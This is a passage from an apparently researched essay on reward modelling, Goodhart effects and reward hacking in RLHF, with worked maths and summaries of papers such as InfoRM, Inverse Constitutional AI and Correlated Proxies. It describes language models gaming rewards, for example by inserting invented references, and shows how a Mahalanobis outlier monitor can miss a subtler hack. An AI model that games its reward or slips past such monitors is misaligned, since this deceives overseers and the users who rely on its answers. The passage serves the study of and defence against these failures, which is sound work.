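| UltraFeedback, four attributes | 53.5 | 57.2 | 62.1 | 70.6 |
| PRISM, known users | 59.8 | 60.1 | 62.9 | 62.6 |
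| PRISM, new users | 62.9 | 60.6 | 59.7 | 62.3 |

The users in the first three tests are artificial. In Pets, half want to talk about cats and half about dogs. In the UltraFeedback tests, users care about qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. PRISM contains the choices of about 1,500 real people in 75 countries, and its last column uses their answers to a survey.

Nam and colleagues report that PLUS improves accuracy by 11 to 77 per cent over a model with no user information. These are relative gains. The 11 per cent matches a rise of about six percentage points, from 56.25 to 62.45 per cent, on the four-attribute test with a larger reward model. The 77 per cent is for Pets, although the accuracies in the paper, 44.15 and 99.80 per cent, imply a gain of 126 per cent. Pets is weak evidence either way, because a model with no user information can only guess, and one word about the user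 is enough to solve the problem.

The last column comes closest to testing whether the summary is sufficient. With two kinds of user, the summary was as useful as a plain statement of what the user wanted. With four attributes, it closed only 37 to 50 per cent of the gap, depending on the reward model. The comparison is imperfect, because a sufficient summary only has to preserve what the history reveals about the user, and the history may not reveal everything.

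The history column doesn't show how much information the summary loses either. A summary of the history can't contain more information about the user than the history does, yet the reward model often did better with the summary, evidently because it had trouble using a long history. PLUS therefore makes information easier to use, but Nam and colleagues did not measure the loss.

The results for real people are less encouraging. PLUS gained three points on new conversations with known users, but it did worse for 308 new users than the model with no user information. Nam and colleagues attribute this to too little data for such varied people.

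GPT-4o also used the summaries to write personalised responses for these new users, which won 72 per cent of comparisons with its default responses. However, the judge was a reward model given the users' survey answers, and a model of this kind predicted new users' actual choices only 62.3 per cent of the time.

People can read the summaries, though some are muddled. One from PRISM contains the sentence "The assistant prefers clear explanations", which attributes the user's preference to the assistant. Nam and colleagues suggest letting users edit their summaries but did not test this. An edit would work only if the reward model treated the words as having their ordinary meaning, which the training does not require. GPT-4o could use the summaries without further training, which is some evidence that the words kept that meaning.

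### Written principles

In constitutional AI, a language model judges responses by a list of written principles, or constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work backwards from a record of choices to a constitution. They look for at most n principles that maximise

agreement(original choices, choices a language model makes using the principles)

A language model suggests principles that would explain the choice in each pair of responses, such as preferring the more polite one. The method groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to the whole record. The final list contains the principles with the largest surplus of correct over incorrect predictions.

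Findeis and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval, which has 648 pairs of responses, each judged by four people. They used 65 pairs to find the principles and 65 others to test them. GPT-4o predicted people's choices about equally well with and without the principles, because its default judgements already matched what people tend to prefer. To get around this, the researchers reversed every choice, then found and tested principles again. GPT-4o agreed with 27 per cent of the reversed choices without principles and 66 per cent with them. With all the data, the figures were 34 and 61 per cent.

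So the principles contain information about the choices. But a much shorter summary would have done better in the smaller test. The one-bit instruction to reverse GPT-4o's usual answers would have scored 73 per cent.

Findeis and colleagues measured agreement but did not measure sufficiency, and they describe the constitution as a lossy compression. Different constitutions may explain the same choices equally well, and a principle that predicts people's choices may not be their reason for making them.

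An advantage of this method is that anyone can read and change the result. The researchers tested principles on about 13,000 choices. In two of the three data sets, a principle that favoured overly long responses was right in 57 to 58 per cent of the cases where it applied. A developer who sees such a principle can delete it before using the list to train another system. The experiments did not test whether people's edits improve the results.

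### A bottleneck inside the reward model

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, compress the responses instead of the record of choices. Their reward model, InfoRM, turns each response into a vector with some random noise and calculates the reward from the vector. It uses a form of the information bottleneck (see "Summaries that lose a little"), in which training tries to maximise

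I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

where X is the pair of responses, S is their vectors and Y is the human choice. The first term rewards information that helps to predict the choice. The second penalises any other information about the responses. Neither term can be calculated exactly, so Miao and colleagues use bounds on them.

InfoRM and a standard reward model were trained on the same choices about helpfulness and harmlessness, starting from each of four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On new choices of the same kind, their scores were within half a percentage point of each other in seven of eight comparisons. On four other benchmarks, InfoRM scored higher in all sixteen comparisons, by 0.4 to 6.2 points.

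The difference was larger when the researchers used the reward models for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to write responses that a reward model scores highly. On questions about helpfulness, GPT-4, used as the judge, rated the InfoRM-trained model's answers better in 41 to 76 per cent of cases and the standard one's better in 9 to 20 per cent. The rest were ties.

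The equal accuracy on familiar data suggests that the bottleneck discards little that a standard reward model would use, but Miao and colleagues did not measure how much relevant information it loses. People also cannot read or correct the vector.

A bottleneck may also keep information that developers would like to remove. People often choose longer answers because they contain more detail, so length helps to predict their choices, and nothing in the objective above favours discarding it. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue that general compression therefore can't guarantee that such biases are removed. They instead penalise information about particular features, such as length, formatting and flattery. Miao and colleagues did find that models trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter answers, so their method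 reduces length bias in practice. Li and colleagues' method gives developers direct control over biases they can name, but it doesn't remove those nobody has noticed.

### How an accurate reward fails

Suppose the true value of an answer is a + b, where a is how thorough it looks and b is how accurate it is. Among the training answers, both are standard normal variables with correlation 0.9. For a given value of a, b averages 0.9a, so the best prediction from a reward model given only a is a + 0.9a = 1.9a.

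On the training answers, this reward explains 95 per cent of the variance in a + b, because the variance of a + b is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8 and the variance of 1.9a is 3.61. It also picks the better of two random answers 93 per cent of the time, far more often than the real reward models above.

Suppose a language model learns to fill its answers with invented references, which raises a by 5 and lowers b by 10. The reward rises by 9.5 and the true value falls by 5. More training data of the same kind would not have prevented this. If the model started from an average answer, its new answer is about 10²⁴⁶ times less probable in the training distribution, so no data set would contain anything like it.

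The reward fails because the language model learned to raise a in a way that breaks its relationship with b. Strong optimisation alone would not cause this failure. If we picked the most thorough-looking of a million training answers, a would be nearly 5 and b would average about 4.4, so the answer would be excellent.

Sometimes selection is enough to cause trouble. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with three possible outputs, whose reward is 60 per cent true acceptability and 40 per cent a misleading feature:

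| Output | True acceptability | Misleading feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

If output 3 is rare before optimisation, reward and acceptability are positively correlated. But a system that maximises the reward chooses output 3, the least acceptable output.

Reward models learned from people can also treat means as ends. Someone may prefer a situation because it is likely to lead to something good, and the model may learn to reward the situation itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a simple example, that even slight confusion of this kind causes severe misalignment when a system maximises the learned reward.

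McKinney, Duan and colleagues, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, point out that researchers mostly test a learned reward on the agent they trained alongside it. They found that the same reward can fail when used to train a new agent from scratch. One likely reason is that the new agent tries things the first one never did.

### How much the error can grow

Let p(x) be the probability of output x in the training data, q(x) its probability after optimisation and e(x) the size of the reward's error on it. The average error after optimisation is

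Σq(x)e(x) = Σp(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · e(x) ≤ max[q(x)/p(x)] · Σp(x)e(x)

The final sum is the average training error, so the error after optimisation is at most that error times the largest ratio of new to old probabilities. If the system can produce an output that had zero probability in training, there is no such limit.

The bound can be exact. Suppose a reward model scores every answer correctly except one, which it overrates by 10. If that answer makes up a millionth of the training data, the average training error is 0.00001, and a test on 20,000 answers has a 2 per cent chance of including it. A system that learns to give this answer every time has an average error of 10, a million times the training error.

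Some ways of using a reward limit how much more probable any answer can become. If a system generates N answers and returns the one with the highest reward, no answer becomes more than N times as probable as before. Picking the best of 100 can therefore multiply the average error by at most 100. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit.

Average error is also only a rough guide to harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies training that gradually shifts probability towards outputs with above-average reward. A common but mediocre output can gain probability first and delay the discovery of a rare, excellent one. Wrongly giving the mediocre output a low reward then makes true value improve faster. Developers therefore can't rank reward models by accuracy alone, because a less accurate one can be better for training.

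### Attributes that the reward omits

The thoroughness example depends on an answer that looks good and is inaccurate. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a more general result about rewards that leave something out. Their model makes four assumptions:

- The world has L attributes, and human utility U increases continuously with each of them.
- Resources are limited. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also increases continuously with each attribute, and every attribute has a minimum.
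- The reward depends on fewer than L attributes and increases continuously with each one it includes.
- The reward never changes, and a machine pushes it as high as it can go.

The theorem also requires that, for any level of utility u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or has utility below u. Then, for any u, however low, the machine eventually drives utility to u or below, as long as the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough.

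Of the possible states with utility of at least u, one has the highest reward. From that state, the machine can lower an omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward includes. The result has a higher reward than any state with utility of at least u, so to maximise the reward, the machine must move to a state with utility below u.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its owners care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The reward includes only the first two.

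Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that revenue and engagement start at 1 while the other two start at 7, for a utility of 16. As the machine shifts resources to revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 and the other two are zero. Without the floor at zero, utility could fall much further, because an omitted attribute could become very negative.

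The theorem concerns rewards that omit an attribute completely. If the reward included all four attributes but gave revenue twice the proper weight, the final utility would be 18.9, much closer to the best possible 20. A summary of human values that gets the weights slightly wrong may therefore do far less damage than one that leaves a value out.

Later work suggests the problem is more general. In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues called a substitute reward "unhackable" if increasing it can never reduce the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports their result that, in any environment, no non-trivial substitute is guaranteed to be unhackable. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider this standard too strict to be useful, because only a rescaled copy of the true reward meets it. They count a reward as hacked only if it correlates with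 the true reward under ordinary behaviour and optimising it leads to a worse outcome than that behaviour. They found this pattern in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-sugar control, and in RLHF.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) extend the argument to very capable systems and measure the information in a reward in bits. If a designer describes people's preferences in a k-bit message, the resulting reward contains at most k bits of information about those preferences. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent maximising almost any fixed reward for outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large number of bits.

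They define a catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance. A robot with an untrained controller falls over and does little harm. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward might rearrange the whole world to increase it. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two outcomes, so the danger comes from competent pursuit of an arbitrary reward.

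This result directly challenges the hope of controlling a powerful AI with a short summary of human values. But it assumes, among other things, a large gap between the robot that falls over and a robot that maximises the best reward anyone could choose without new information about people's preferences. If the designer and the machine already knew roughly what people value, that reward might work well and the gap could disappear. So the number of bits needed depends on how much the machine knows before it receives the summary.

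### Updating the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes that the reward never changes. If people can replace it regularly, they can avoid the loss. The method uses what the paper calls the sensitivity of each attribute:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

An attribute's sensitivity is the gain in utility per unit of resources spent on it. The reward should include the attributes with the highest sensitivity. Small increases in this reward also increase utility, provided the machine doesn't waste resources. People replace the reward as the sensitivities change.

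On the recommendation website, the sensitivity of an attribute is 1/(2sᵢ), so it is highest for scarce attributes. At the start, it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being. The owners are therefore right to reward the first two until all four attributes equal 5, when they should stop the machine.

The method requires the people in charge to know how much each attribute matters at the moment, including those the current reward omits, and to act before the machine has changed the world too much. The machine must let them change the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine might also waste resources, the only strategy with a guaranteed result is to switch it off immediately.

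The case for updating is theoretical, and it leaves open how people would notice an omission. Readable summaries could help because a user can see, for example, that a paragraph about their preferences doesn't mention privacy, but can't see this in a vector. An update also requires evidence about the missing attribute, which old records may not contain if someone summarised them for a different goal (see "Summaries for making decisions").

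### Staying close to the training distribution

Another remedy is to limit how far optimisation can move a system from its original behaviour. RLHF usually does this by subtracting a KL penalty, which is proportional to the relative entropy D(q ‖ p). But relative entropy averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so it can remain small even when a few ratios are very large.

Take the reward that overrates one answer in a million by 10. If a system gives that answer a tenth of the time, the relative entropy is only about 1.5 bits, but the average error rises from 0.00001 to 1. The chi-squared divergence,

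χ² = Σq(x)²/p(x) − 1

reacts much more strongly to large ratios, and here it is about 10,000.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that limiting this divergence can guarantee an improvement in true reward. A simple version of such a guarantee measures both rewards in standard deviations under the original behaviour. If their correlation is r, then

gain in true reward ≥ r × (gain in learned reward) − √[(1 − r²)χ²]

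The derivation splits the true reward into r times the learned reward and a remainder uncorrelated with the learned reward. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits how much a change in distribution can shift the remainder's average.

In the thoroughness example, r² is 0.95. If the learned reward rises by one standard deviation and χ² is 4, the true reward must rise by at least 0.53 standard deviations. If the learned reward rises by two but χ² is 100, the bound is −0.29, so improvement isn't guaranteed. With r = 0.5 (r² = 0.25), improvement isn't guaranteed even in the first case. A less accurate learned reward therefore requires a tighter limit on χ².

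Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend comparing all the situations a system encounters, not only the actions it takes in each one, because a small change in steering can take a car somewhere new. In their tests, penalties based on this broader comparison improved true reward in every environment. The chi-squared version often did better than the relative entropy version and was less sensitive to the strength of the penalty.

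These limits help little if the reward is wrong about ordinary behaviour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two faulty rewards in a small model where the true reward starts at 0.31. One overrates outputs that are initially rare. Optimising it raises the true reward to about 0.67 before strong optimisation lowers it to 0.40, so stopping early would help. The other overrates an output that is already common, and optimising it lowers the true reward from the start. Even under a tight limit on departure, one method reached a true reward of only 0.04 while the faulty reward was 0.87. An error on a common output should at least show up in ordinary testing, unlike an error on one answer in a million.

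Stopping early is one way to limit optimisation. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a stopping rule that provably avoids the point where further optimisation reduces true reward. Similarly, in Marklund and colleagues' model of powerful agents, limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. But a system kept close to familiar behaviour is less likely to find something much better than what people already do.

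### Flagging outliers

Miao and colleagues use InfoRM's vectors to detect reward hacking. They record the vectors for a language model's responses before RLHF and calculate their mean μ and covariance Σ. For a later response with vector s, they compute the squared Mahalanobis distance

d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

which measures how unusual the vector is, allowing for how much each component normally varies and how the components vary together. If the original vectors are approximately normal, d² has a known distribution. The method flags a response if a distance that large would occur less than 1 per cent of the time.

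To check the flags, the researchers asked GPT-4 to look for known signs of reward hacking, such as excessive caution, repetition and answers that miss the point. The responses GPT-4 identified were consistently outliers in InfoRM's vectors, across four language models and fifteen data sets. Outliers in a standard reward model's vectors were not a reliable sign of hacking. The share of flagged responses stayed low early in training and rose sharply later, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training.

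Miao and colleagues also add a distance penalty by subtracting a multiple of d from the reward during training. On questions about harmlessness, InfoRM without any penalty beat a standard reward model with a KL penalty for two of the four language models and lost for the other two. With the distance penalty, InfoRM won more often than it lost for all four. It also did better with this penalty than with a KL penalty, especially on helpfulness. GPT-4 judged all these comparisons and also identified the hacked responses, so both checks could miss a form of hacking that GPT-4 doesn't recognise.

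A detector of this kind can use only the information in the summary. In the thoroughness example, a = 5 is so rare in the training data that the method would flag it. But suppose the language model raises a by only 1 and lowers b by 10. The reward rises by 1.9 and the true value falls by 9, but the detector does not flag the answer because a = 1 is ordinary. Catching it would require checking accuracy itself, which the reward model leaves out.
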